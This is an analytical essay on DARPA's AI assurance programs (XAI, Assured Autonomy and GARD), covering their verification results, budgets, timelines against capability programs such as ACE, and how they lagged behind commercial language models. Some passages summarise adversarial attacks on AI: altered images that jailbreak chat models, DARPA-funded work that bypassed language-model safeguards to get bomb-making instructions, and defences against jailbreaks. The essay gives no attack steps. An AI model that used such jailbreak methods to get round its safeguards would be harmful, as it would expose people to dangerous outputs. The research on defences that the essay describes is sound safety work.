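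The Vanderbilt team applied ReSonAte to the BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines on the seafloor and avoids rocks and plants. According to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), the goal of the vehicle's assurance case was to make each risk as low as reasonably practicable, a common standard in safety engineering.

A live risk estimate is more useful to an operator than a report written years earlier. But someone still has to estimate how likely each cause is and how often each safeguard works. For rare failures these numbers may be little better than guesses, and recalculating them every second doesn't make them more accurate.

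### What DARPA reported

In its January 2020 statement on the first phase, DARPA described three demonstrations as successes:

- **Air.** Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on a simulator and a small test aircraft. During a live exercise, the aircraft detected an obstacle and steered round it. It also stopped when something obscured the camera or added noise to its images.
- **Ground.** HRL put its tools on an Army off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR. The vehicle followed a planned path and avoided obstacles by sorting laser measurements into ground and everything else. HRL used computer-checked proofs for parts of the system.
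- **Underwater.** Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on a vehicle that inspected structures on the seafloor without a map of the area.

The teams worked with real machines or realistic simulators, so they had to deal with practical problems that a purely mathematical project could have avoided. But DARPA gave no failure rates, false-alarm rates or numbers of trials. It said the air teams' tools could "provably" improve safety, but didn't state exactly what the teams had proved. The main benefits it described for the underwater vehicle were savings in time and energy, which are improvements in capability as much as in assurance.

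Neema cautioned that important work remained before anyone could use the technologies in the real world. The second phase would try to make them work at larger scale, cover more hazards and cope better with changes in the environment.

It is hard to tell how far the later phases got. The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a toolbox, publications, workshops and a competition for neural-network verification, but no measurements of safety. Without final results, outsiders can't check whether the teams met the targets Neema suggested in 2017.

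### How much can verification handle?

The size of a network is a poor guide to how much researchers have proved about it. In one example from Karsai, Vanderbilt's tools verified VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, in less than ten minutes on a single processor core. VGG16 has about 70 times as many parameters as the larger taxiing network, but the proof covered only one kind of noise, at no more than 0.00000002 times its full strength. Shadows, rain and changes in viewing angle would all alter a picture far more.

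Katz and colleagues instead used a much smaller image and proved something useful about a moving aircraft. Researchers can often prove such results for a large network over a very narrow range of inputs, or for a small network over a wider range. A vehicle in ordinary use may need both a large network and a wide range of inputs.

They also need a written description of what counts as safe. Boeing could state its taxiing requirement in metres because a runway has a centreline. Nobody has an equally exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by writing a rule for the whole vehicle, such as a minimum distance from people, but they still have to describe what the camera might see.

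Another approach is to accept a statistical guarantee. *SAVER* (2024) presents a toolbox that uses random samples to calculate how likely a system is to meet its requirement. It tests the toolbox on the same aircraft, runway and speed that Katz and colleagues used, but adds random noise to every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline and had 100 metres, or 20 seconds, to get within 1 metre of it. The toolbox could not show that the aircraft would do so at least 90% of the time. This suggests how much a guarantee can depend on the quality of the pictures, though it doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which had a different target and did not include the noise.

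Buyers also need to know when to use each method and how much evidence is enough. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, credited the program with advancing formal methods and run-time monitoring. But they said gaps would remain hard to identify until researchers worked out how these methods fit into systems engineering, the process that takes a machine from design through testing to maintenance. They also found no framework for comparing how thorough or effective the methods were. Wigness worked at the Army Research Laboratory, so this assessment came partly from within the military, which the program was meant to help.

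Ellis and colleagues made a first attempt at such a framework by sorting methods by whether they help developers, buyers or maintainers. The sorting helps with planning, but buyers can't use it to determine how low a failure rate must be or how many monitors are enough.

More recent work still treats verification as one source of evidence among several. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the program's underwater vehicle as an example of how hard it is to assure a machine in a harsh environment that it can only partly observe. Its account combines verification of the learned parts with run-time monitoring, fault handling, battery management and a structured safety argument. The results described here suggest that an engineer in 2026 could reasonably hope to prove a precise claim about a small network under well-described conditions, but would need testing, monitors and a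 safe fallback for much of what the vehicle might meet outside those conditions.

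## Inside DARPA, did assurance move as fast as capability work?

Once started, DARPA's assurance programs seem to have moved about as fast as its capability programs. XAI and Assured Autonomy each received about as much money as a comparable capability program, and Assured Autonomy had software on real vehicles within two and a half years. But most of the extra AI money DARPA requested for 2020 was for new capability programs, so assurance's share of the total shrank.

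Comparing programs inside one agency is the fairest test available. DARPA programs share the same contracting powers and have managers who serve short terms, so if one program is much slower than another, procedure is unlikely to be the main reason.

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), DARPA's best-known AI capability program of the period, is an imperfect comparison for the three assurance programs because it belonged to a different office. Also, its first manager, Dan Javorsek, was a serving Air Force officer, so DARPA didn't need its special hiring authority to recruit him.

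### Where the money went

DARPA justifies its budget to Congress in documents called exhibits, which divide each large area of research into projects and programs. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are for the AI project in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for applied research in information technology. The 2020 figures are requests.

| Program | Purpose | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
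|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | Explaining AI decisions | 17.4 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| Assured Autonomy | Assuring machines that learn | 15.7 | 17.5 | 25.6 |
| Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA) | Finding rival explanations of events in conflicting sources | 16.9 | 17.8 | 25.0 |
| LORELEI | Processing languages with few translators | 19.2 | 9.1 | 4.0 |
| Human-Machine Symbiosis | AI that works with people as a colleague | – | 8.6 | 16.9 |
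| Automated Knowledge Acquisition | Combining data from different sources | – | – | 24.1 |
| Accelerating AI | Automating slow military processes | – | – | 24.1 |
| KAIROS | Recognising complex sequences of events | – | – | 15.5 |
| Added by Congress | General AI research | – | 25.0 | – |
| **Total** | | **69.2** | **96.9** | **161.2** |
| **XAI and Assured Autonomy as a share** | | **48%** | **38%** | **32%** |

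Only XAI and Assured Autonomy count as assurance here, because their main purpose was to help people judge whether an AI system would behave properly. Scherlis, who directed the DARPA office that ran both programs, grouped them similarly in slides on the engineering of AI systems, but he included a third program, on designing machines that combine software and physical parts. That program has no line in the AI project.

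DARPA also paid for assurance of conventional software, for example through a program on designing military systems to withstand cyberattacks. Including such work would make the assurance total much larger, but the total would no longer measure interest in AI safety.

As the project grew, the combined budget of XAI and Assured Autonomy rose by 56%, from $33.1 million in 2018 to $51.6 million in the 2020 request. XAI's budget rose by 49% and Assured Autonomy's by 63%, compared with 48% for AIDA, the capability program closest to them in size. The two assurance programs were the largest in the project in the 2020 request.

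The assurance programs' share fell because funding for the rest of the project tripled. Three new programs, none of them mainly about assurance, accounted for $63.7 million of the 2020 request. Without them, the assurance share would have been 53%.

The money Congress added in 2019 also lowered assurance's share. DARPA planned to spend it on recognising patterns of events and on adapting language and image software to chemistry data, although the funding's title, "DARPA Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence", was broad enough to cover assurance.

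Accelerating AI is the hardest program to classify. Its applications included automating the approval of military software, which is a form of assurance, but also vetting people and restoring movement to patients with damaged nervous systems. Counting the whole program as assurance would raise the 2020 share to 47%, almost the 2018 level. That would overstate the share, but it shows that the size of the decline depends heavily on how this one program is classified.

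GARD is missing from the table because it had no budget line in this project, although DARPA planned to start it in December 2019, early in fiscal year 2020. DARPA probably budgeted for it elsewhere. If GARD had been in this project and cost as much as XAI that year, the assurance share would have been about 41%, still lower than in 2018. The $10 million request for GARD's final year is not a reliable basis for estimating its earlier budgets.

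GARD may have been funded from DARPA's basic research budget. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for basic research lists a maths and computing project whose funding grew from $174.7 million in 2018 to a requested $220.8 million in 2020. DARPA attributed the 2020 increase in basic research to more AI work. But the project also funded social science and awards to young academics, so its total includes more than AI spending.

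### AI Next

The AI project grew much faster than DARPA had expected. In February 2018, DARPA planned to spend $90.8 million on it in 2020, according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018). A year later, it requested $161.2 million for 2020. Between the two budgets, DARPA had announced AI Next, a campaign to invest $2 billion in AI over five years.

The campaign covered much more than this one project. The trade publication Inside Defense reported that DARPA requested $409 million for AI research in 2020. XAI and Assured Autonomy would have made up 13% of that. The share for assurance was probably higher, because the request likely also included GARD and perhaps other assurance work.

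Totals like these are uncertain because the Pentagon has no settled definition of AI research. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) searched the descriptions of 2,312 lines of research in the 2020 budget documents to identify AI research. They warned that managers may have used fashionable AI terms for work that involved little AI, and advised readers to treat the results as a guide to priorities more than as exact sums.

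They classed 287 of those lines as AI research, and only 11 (4%) mentioned "trust". DARPA used the word in its descriptions of two of the eight programs in its AI project for 2020, XAI and Assured Autonomy. By this measure, DARPA gave assurance more attention than the Pentagon as a whole did. But the measure is crude, because a search for "trust" could miss a program on robustness and include Accelerating AI, which used "trustworthiness" to describe people.

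### A program that disappeared

DARPA also proposed an assurance program that dropped out of its project's budget within a year. In February 2018, it requested $9 million to start Adversarial AI for RF (radio frequency). The program was meant to protect military AI from attempts to fool it, particularly in electronic warfare, and to make it more reliable. DARPA also wanted the AI to explain its recommendations where possible. The work would cover attacks as well as defences, so only part of it was assurance.

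By March 2019, the program no longer had a budget line in that project. The two remaining programs both used AI to improve radio use, and together they had $5.3 million more for 2019 than DARPA had requested for them.

Assurance may have lost money to capability work here, or DARPA may have moved the program to another part of the budget or used some of its ideas in GARD, which it announced in early 2019. The February 2018 request shows that people at DARPA were already planning research on deceiving AI a year before the agency invited proposals for GARD. So at least the last year of GARD's start lag wasn't due to DARPA being unaware of the problem.

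### From announcement to result

DARPA announced ACE in May 2019, three months after it invited proposals for GARD. ACE used dogfights to develop AI that could fly alongside human pilots. In August 2020, AI programs from eight teams fought one another in a simulator. The winner, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

AI software first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023, it flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take over.

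The table compares these milestones with the assurance programs. The assurance dates are those of public reports or releases, so the teams may have had results earlier.

| Program | Announced | Early public result | Months | On a real vehicle | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | August 2016 | Report on first phase, May 2019 | 33 | Not required | – |
| Assured Autonomy | August 2017 | Vehicle demonstrations, reported January 2020 | 29 | Reported January 2020 | 29 |
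| GARD | February 2019 | Public release of tools, December 2021 | 34 | Not required | – |
| ACE | May 2019 | Simulated dogfights, August 2020 | 15 | December 2022 | 43 |

ACE had something to show in about half the time. GARD opened before ACE, but Intel and Georgia Tech announced that they would lead a GARD team only four months before ACE's simulated dogfights.

Assured Autonomy reached a real vehicle 14 months faster than ACE. Steering a small aircraft round an obstacle is much easier and less dangerous than flying a fighter jet in mock combat, so the shorter time doesn't mean that its teams worked more efficiently. ACE took 28 months to get from the simulated win to the first flight. Some of that time probably went on making the software safe enough to fly with people on board, so assurance can delay a capability program too.

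Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems (RFMLS), which aimed to teach radios and radar to recognise particular transmitters and unusual signals, is a closer match to Assured Autonomy in budget and timing. Both programs began work in fiscal year 2018. Over the three years to 2020, DARPA budgeted $57.5 million for RFMLS and $58.8 million for Assured Autonomy.

DARPA planned for the RFMLS teams to begin putting their software into radio hardware in fiscal year 2020, to prepare for field tests. Assured Autonomy had reported its vehicle demonstrations by January 2020. On this evidence, the assurance program moved at least as fast, although this compares a plan with a reported result.

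None of these milestones involved a system in regular service. The X-62A is a test aircraft, and DARPA was still testing AI on F-16s with the Air Force in March 2024, according to the US Department of Defense's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters* (2024). GARD's tools had reached the CDAO by then, 61 months after the program opened, but their delivery doesn't show that the CDAO relied on them.

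### Why did ACE have a result sooner?

Different procedures may explain part of the gap in speed. DARPA ran the simulated dogfights as a contest to attract AI developers, separately from ACE's main research. XAI's teams had to build new systems and then get two ethics approvals before testing them on people. DARPA could have held an early contest for assurance too, and it considered an open competition for XAI. Holding a contest was a program design choice, and no rule reserved that faster route for capability work.

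Funding is a weaker explanation. XAI and Assured Autonomy had budgets similar to those of AIDA and RFMLS, so DARPA doesn't seem to have underfunded them. ACE may have had more to spend because fighter aircraft are expensive to fly, but a contest in a simulator doesn't require aircraft.

The science of assurance may be harder than capability work. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency describing the field as "increasingly pessimistic", because defences might prove much harder to develop than attacks. In its summary of GARD, DARPA added that attackers needed less and less knowledge of the target system.

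Assurance also needs more evidence than a demonstration does. If the AI pilot had the same chance, p, of winning each simulated fight, independently of the others, its chance of winning five in a row would be p⁵, which is 5% when p is about 0.55. A 5–0 result is therefore good evidence that the AI would win more than 55% of such fights. That is impressive against an experienced pilot, but a safety system would need evidence of a failure rate well below 45%.

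A tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs, because a system that fails exactly that often has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Even then, the result would apply only to the conditions tested. An assurance team can work as fast as a capability team and still take much longer to reach a reliable result.

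DARPA's later programs fit this explanation. DARPA announced *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, on measuring what AI systems can do, in June 2024, and SABER, on securing military AI, in March 2025. It would have had less reason to start them if the earlier programs had solved the problem, though new kinds of AI had also created new work by then.

The other likely explanation is that ACE had a customer in the Air Force, which wanted to know whether AI could fly a fighter and had pilots and a test aircraft to offer. Javorsek was an Air Force pilot, so he knew what the service needed and whom to ask for help.

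Assured Autonomy had some of the same support from the partners that supplied its vehicles, though a partner who lends a vehicle for a test may have no plans to buy the result. GARD's position was more difficult because the Pentagon did not form its eventual customer, the CDAO, until 2022, three years after the program opened. Turek called the CDAO a logical partner for DARPA, DefenseScoop reported. An earlier office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, could have filled that role.

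DARPA's budget plans also suggest that the assurance programs had weaker links to customers. Two capability programs in the AI project, AIDA and LORELEI, and two assurance programs, XAI and Assured Autonomy, ran throughout 2018 to 2020. For 2020, DARPA planned to have AIDA's "transition partners" assess its results and to demonstrate LORELEI to "potential transition sponsors". Its plans for XAI and Assured Autonomy mentioned no such partners, although it planned to test Assured Autonomy's methods on vehicles that interested the military. These plans are only short summaries. AIDA is also a better comparison than LORELEI, because LORELEI was close to finishing, when finding a customer becomes urgent, and AIDA was not.

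A few hand-picked programs can't show which explanation matters most. ACE had a keen customer, a clear way to win and an early contest, so its speed could have come from any of them. ACE is also famous because it succeeded, and comparing assurance with a capability program that stalled would make assurance look fast.

A better test would cover every AI program that DARPA began between, say, 2015 and 2020, including those it ended early. Researchers could record when each program was announced, what it cost, whether a military office had agreed to use the results, and how long it took to meet its first target. They could then compare assurance and capability programs with similar budgets and customers. They would still need to decide which results count as equal, since 3,000 safe runs and one dogfight victory are very different achievements.

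## Did the research keep pace with commercial AI?

DARPA took up each problem fairly early, but commercial AI changed a great deal while the programs were running. Funded work began one to six years after well-known papers had raised each problem for deep neural networks. When GARD ended in March 2024, the leading AI systems were general-purpose language models, but GARD's shared tests still covered images, video and sound. Some GARD-funded researchers had moved faster, publishing work on language models within two months of ChatGPT's release.

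### How late did DARPA start?

XAI started about three years after the 2014 work on visualising a network's layers that DARPA cited in its announcement. DARPA began designing the program in 2015, so someone there had noticed the problem within about a year of that work.

For Assured Autonomy, the lag depends on which paper counts as the first. Pulina and Tacchella verified a very small neural network in 2010. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues, introduced the best-known early method for larger networks and tested it on networks meant to help aircraft avoid collisions. Vanderbilt's contract began 14 months later.

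GARD's lag was longer than Draper's recollection suggests. He dated the first papers on adversarial AI to about 2015, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had shown in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that tiny changes to an image could make a network mislabel it.

| Program | Early paper | Funded work began | Start lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | Visualising a network's layers, 2014 | May 2017 | About 3 years |
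| Assured Autonomy | *Reluplex*, February 2017 | April 2018 | 14 months |
| GARD | *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, December 2013 | December 2019 (planned) | 6 years |

The order of the programs means little, because it depends on the starting points chosen. Counting from Pulina and Tacchella would give Assured Autonomy a lag of about eight years, the longest of the three. The six-year lag for GARD also depends partly on definition, since researchers elsewhere were already working on the problem. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, published by Madry, Makelov and colleagues in June 2017, set out the field's best-known defence, a form of adversarial training that DARPA later suggested as a baseline for GARD. DARPA joined the field two and a half years after that paper appeared.

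### What had changed by the end?

The table compares what each program studied with the leading AI systems when it finished.

| Program | Ended | What its teams mostly studied | Leading AI systems at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | 2021 | Image and video classifiers, and agents in simulated vehicles and games | GPT-3, which writes text, and DALL-E, which makes pictures from written descriptions |
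| Assured Autonomy | Planned for April 2022; two contracts ran until August and September 2024 | Networks that help vehicles steer and avoid obstacles | GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 in April 2022; GPT-4o and o1 in September 2024 |
| GARD | Around March 2024 | Image classifiers, object detectors and speech recognition | GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini, which take both text and images |

XAI does reasonably well on this test. Hospitals, factories and armed forces were still interested in image classifiers in 2021, and most people had never used a language model. But many of XAI's methods were designed for systems that chose one answer from a short list. A heat map can show which part of a picture led a network to choose "woodpecker". A language model writes a paragraph through hundreds of successive word choices, so it is much less clear which decision an explanation should cover.

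Assured Autonomy's networks were tiny compared with the leading models. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 87,000 times as many as the larger taxiing network, though the two were built for very different tasks. Driverless cars are a better comparison. Waymo opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, during the program's second phase. Commercial developers were putting learned systems on public roads while researchers were still working out how to prove that a small network would keep an aircraft on a runway.

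The mismatch is largest for GARD, although its subject had not become obsolete. Chatbots that accept images share some weaknesses with image classifiers. In August 2023, Qi, Huang and colleagues reported in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that an altered picture could get such a model to ignore its safety training. Military users still need systems that recognise objects. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limited that later program to "discriminative AI", meaning models that classify things rather than generate text or pictures.

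DARPA's research looks more relevant when compared with what the Pentagon was likely to put on a drone than with what AI companies were building. The comparison with companies matters more to the dispute about government safety research, because the worry is that such research will fall behind them.

### "A distant curiosity"

The XAI retrospective by Gunning and colleagues, published in December 2021, shows how little the program's leaders expected this change. They recalled that the popular press in 2015 was full of speculation about superintelligence, and wrote that by 2021 the "AI apocalypse" had faded from an imminent danger to "a distant curiosity".

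OpenAI released ChatGPT less than a year later. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park, England, warning that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

None of this proves that a catastrophe was close, and people can sign statements for many reasons. The remark was also an aside in an article about explanation methods. But it poorly predicted what governments and AI companies would soon worry about, and the people who made it had spent years running an AI assurance program.

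Officials in the same DARPA office misjudged the pace again in late 2023. At an event for prospective performers, they said that progress on the most advanced models was slowing a little, partly because of a chip shortage, and that this gave DARPA "a little bit of breathing space". They also thought that people who expected human-level AI soon were too optimistic, and that some very hard problems would remain however large the models became. They may still be right about the hard problems, but the breathing space did not last, judging by the growth rates that researchers have measured since.

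### Did GARD take up language models?

A manager who wanted to add chatbots to GARD in 2023 would have had some basis in the program's rules. In the 2019 announcement, DARPA listed text among the optional extra inputs that teams could defend, and the program was also to cover newly published attacks.

At least one GARD award did pay for research on language models. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, list GARD among their funders in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which came out that January. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a computer recognise text written by a particular model. Theirs works like this:

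1. Before the model picks each word, a program uses the previous word to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list.
2. The program makes the green words slightly more likely, so the model uses more of them than it otherwise would.
3. A detector that knows the rule recreates the lists and counts the green words.

If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who knows nothing about the lists will use about 50 green words per 100. The chance of using 75 or more is about 1 in 3.5 million, so a text with that many almost certainly came from the watermarked model. Real systems work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up that June, also acknowledges GARD.

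This was a quick and useful response to a new problem, but it was fairly far from GARD's purpose, because a watermark helps people identify what a model wrote but doesn't stop an attacker from deceiving the model. DARPA also shares the credit with six other funders named in the January acknowledgements: two military research offices, the National Science Foundation, Amazon, Capital One and Open Philanthropy.

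GARD's shared tests did not make the same shift to language models. Two Six Technologies (2023) still listed only vision and sound tasks for its testbed, with a risk assessment tool for language models listed separately. Armory's public code has settings for seven rounds of evaluation, and the seventh covers object detection and tracking. Turek's description of GARD's defences, which DefenseScoop reported in March 2024, was still about noise patterns and physical objects such as stickers.

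Draper's account of GARD's purpose may explain why. In 2023 he told the Open Source Initiative that ChatGPT showed how powerful AI had become. But he said GARD was about opponents who stop an AI system from doing its job, whereas OpenAI had worried about people misusing a system that worked correctly. He left misuse to regulators and policy experts.

That distinction is hard to keep for chatbots. In a "jailbreak", a user words a request so that the model breaks its safety rules. The user is misusing the model, but is also giving it a manipulated input that makes it misbehave, which is very close to what GARD was set up to study.

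DARPA did fund research on jailbreaks in at least one program. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Velasquez, a DARPA program manager, told a defence conference about work he had funded "under one of my programs" that completely bypassed the safeguards of language models. The researchers got ChatGPT to explain how to make a bomb. Velasquez was running several programs and didn't name this one in the remarks the newspaper quoted, so this is not good evidence about GARD.

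### Would GARD's methods have worked on chatbots?

Some of what GARD's teams knew would not have transferred to language models. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), from a group that overlapped with the watermark researchers, tried familiar kinds of defence on them. An attacker can sometimes fool an image classifier after calculating just once how each pixel affects the answer, but the text attacks of the time needed thousands of runs of the model.

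This made it hard to use adversarial training, the standard defence for images, because developers have to create fresh attacks throughout training, and doing that with text would have taken far too much computation. The researchers instead used harmful requests written by people to train a small chatbot to refuse. The training reduced the share of harmful requests it complied with from 95% to 89%. When an attacker added specially optimised text to the requests, the share fell only from 96% to 95%.

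Simpler defences did better with text than they had with images. Filters that block strange-looking text and programs that reword a request before the model reads it were promising, though the researchers warned that stronger attacks might change this. They also criticised their own field for concentrating on small, strictly measured changes to an input, made by an attacker who knows everything about the model, and said parts of that work had "outlived their usefulness".

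The researchers' experience with images still taught them which kinds of defence to try, and to test each one against an attacker who adapts to it. These lessons transferred to chatbots much better than adversarial training did.

### The arithmetic of a four-year program

A fixed program has trouble keeping pace with any field that grows exponentially. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa, West and colleagues measured tasks by how long skilled people took to do them. They found that the length of task the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 207 days. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months.

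Over a 48-month program (1,461 days), the length of task a model can handle would double about seven times at the slower rate, a 130-fold increase, and twelve times at the faster rate, an increase of about 4,000-fold. If the best model could handle a one-minute task when the program began, the best model at the end could handle a task of a little over two hours at the slower rate, or 68 hours at the faster one.

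| Period | Length in days | Growth if doubling takes 207 days | Growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD's announcement to its planned start | 292 | 2.7-fold | 5-fold |
| One 18-month phase | 548 | 6-fold | 23-fold |
| A 48-month program | 1,461 | 130-fold | 4,000-fold |
| GARD's announcement to its planned end | 1,753 | 350-fold | 22,000-fold |

These numbers only illustrate the mismatch, because Kwa and colleagues studied mostly software tasks. Object detectors did not become 130 times better during GARD, and a defence does not lose value in proportion to a model's skill at programming.

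The table shows that choosing teams and signing contracts took a sixth of the time between GARD's announcement and its planned end, and the four-year plan took the rest. The length of the plan, and how easily a manager can change it, therefore matter more to the delay here than purchasing rules do.

DARPA knew about the problem. At the late 2023 event, someone asked how its programs could stay relevant when AI was moving so fast. Officials from DARPA gave several answers:

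- They would stop a program if outside progress overtook it, and start again or do something else.
- They would begin with the smallest program that could test the main idea, and spend more if it worked.
- They would give teams access to AI companies' own models, so that the teams' tools improved as the models did.
- They would avoid problems that companies were about to solve anyway.

One official went further when discussing tools for cyber operations, saying that the traditional program, with a set number of years and a handover at the end, was "becoming nonsensical".

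Starting small should help, since a team that can change direction after 18 months has far less growth to cope with. Avoiding work that companies will soon do is sensible for capability research, because DARPA can't outspend them, but it is riskier for assurance. Officials gave models that combine text and images as an example of something to leave to industry, but a company eager to build such a model won't necessarily study its failures as carefully. If DARPA avoided a whole type of model for this reason, it could miss the safety research as well.

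### Interpretability outside government

Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally, and overlaps with what XAI called deep explanation. Researchers at AI companies started with much the same systems as DARPA's teams. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, at Google, published *Feature Visualization* in November 2017, six months after XAI's work began. It showed how to generate pictures that reveal what different parts of an image classifier respond to. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, by then mostly at OpenAI, traced how neurons in a classifier combine simple shapes into more complicated ones, such as a car.

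The companies' researchers then turned to language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* in December 2021, the same month as the XAI retrospective. They studied very small language models with the same basic design as the large ones. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had found millions of recognisable concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released less than three months earlier.

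University teams could hardly have matched Anthropic's research on its own models, because the company doesn't let outsiders inspect their internal workings. Government procedure had little to do with the gap. Company researchers also had a different goal from DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI), as they mainly wanted to understand the models themselves. XAI still produced far more evidence than the companies did on whether explanations help a drone operator.

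Safety researchers at companies were early in other areas too. The harmful requests used in the 2023 experiment on chatbot defences came from a collection that Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had published in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

### Did DARPA's money reach this research?

Some of the research kept pace. The clearest example begins with network dissection, a method that checks whether a neuron in an image classifier responds to a particular concept, such as a lamp or a tree. Bau, Zhou and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced it in *Network Dissection* in April 2017. XAI's teams started in May, so the program did not produce the idea, though the retrospective includes the method among the techniques the teams explored.

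DARPA's contribution came afterwards, through *GAN Dissection* (2018), whose acknowledgements list the agency's XAI program as one of several funders. In this paper, Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to networks that generate pictures. When they switched off the neurons linked to trees, for example, the trees disappeared from the picture.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) thank Open Philanthropy, XAI and another DARPA program in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which studies where a language model stores a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They scrambled the name of the subject inside the model, then restored the model's original internal values one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. After finding the important places, they changed the model's parameters so that it behaved as though the tower were in Rome.

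This became one of the best-known early papers on how language models store facts, so XAI's influence reached further than its list of image classifiers and simulated vehicles suggests. But the paper doesn't show that company interpretability research grew out of DARPA's, since Olah's group had its own line of research and its own employers.

Interpretability has become a much larger field since XAI ended, and companies use it in some of their safety testing, but they can't yet use it to certify that a model is safe. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their method for tracing a model's reasoning gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. As of 2026, researchers have no agreed way to tell how much of a model they must understand before anyone should rely on it.

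### Judging research by what it leaves behind

DARPA's defenders can reply that this comparison is too strict. In March 2024, Turek said the agency is usually "very early in the research pipeline", DefenseScoop reported. On this view, nobody should expect a program designed in 2016 to explain the chatbots of 2023, and the proper test is whether it left behind good methods and people who could use them. That is reasonable, but the test needs limits, or any later success by anyone DARPA once funded would count in its favour.

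Citations and prizes give a rough idea of influence. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* won an outstanding paper award at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. But citation counts cannot measure how much GARD, one of seven funders, contributed to the paper.

XAI's influence is mixed. Explainable AI became a major research topic, but the count by Suh and colleagues suggests that very few researchers followed the program's example by testing their explanations on people.

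Of the tools, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has the best claim to having kept pace. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that the Linux Foundation's AI arm had recently promoted the toolbox to "graduated" status because it was active and gaining users. DARPA can take only part of the credit, since the toolbox began outside GARD.

The researchers' careers may be the strongest part of the defence of DARPA's programs. Bau now runs a research group at Northeastern University and leads a project, funded by the National Science Foundation, that lets academics study the inside of large models they could not afford to run themselves. The Maryland researchers moved from altered images to watermarks and chatbot defences within months. These are only a few successful cases, and talented researchers might have done the same with other funding. Still, both groups changed subject much faster than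 DARPA changed its programs, and DARPA partly funded the work that let them do so.

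## Did the results reach systems in use?

Some of the programs' software reached the part of the Pentagon that tests AI. In March 2024, Turek said that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the CDAO. The CDAO's test software has since included tools that build on work from GARD and XAI. There is much less evidence that anyone has relied on these tools to decide whether a vehicle or weapon was fit for service. A year after the handover, DARPA was arguing for a new program on the grounds that nobody knew how secure the military's AI systems were.

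### Why DARPA struggles to hand things over

DARPA depends on other organisations to finish and maintain what it starts, and officials have long worried about this handover. Richardson's *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001) was a study for the agency. The Pentagon's inspector general published an audit, *The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's Transition of Advanced Information Technology Programs*, in 2002.

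The Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at the problem again in November 2015. Its auditors tried to work out how many of the 150 programs DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014 had produced something a military user took up. They found some successes but couldn't calculate a reliable rate, because DARPA was inconsistent about what it counted.

Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes one of the disputed cases, a project to stop algae and barnacles from growing on ships. DARPA counted it as a transition because the work had gone on to further development, but GAO did not because the program's funding had ended. The Pentagon had no standard definition of a transition to settle the disagreement.

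GAO then took a random sample of ten programs and looked for what the successful ones had in common. It identified four factors:

- The military or a commercial market wanted the technology.
- The program belonged to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest.
- The researchers worked with the organisations that might take over the results.
- The program achieved clearly defined technical goals.

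The auditors considered the first two the most important and could generally see them when a program began. Ten cases can suggest causes but are too few to show how much each one matters.

GAO also criticised DARPA's leaders for treating transition as a secondary priority and leaving it to program managers, who received little training in it. The leaders' regular program reviews did not consistently cover plans for handing over the results. DARPA had mostly stayed out of the Pentagon's special transition programs because it found their requirements hard to meet within the three to five years its own programs usually last.

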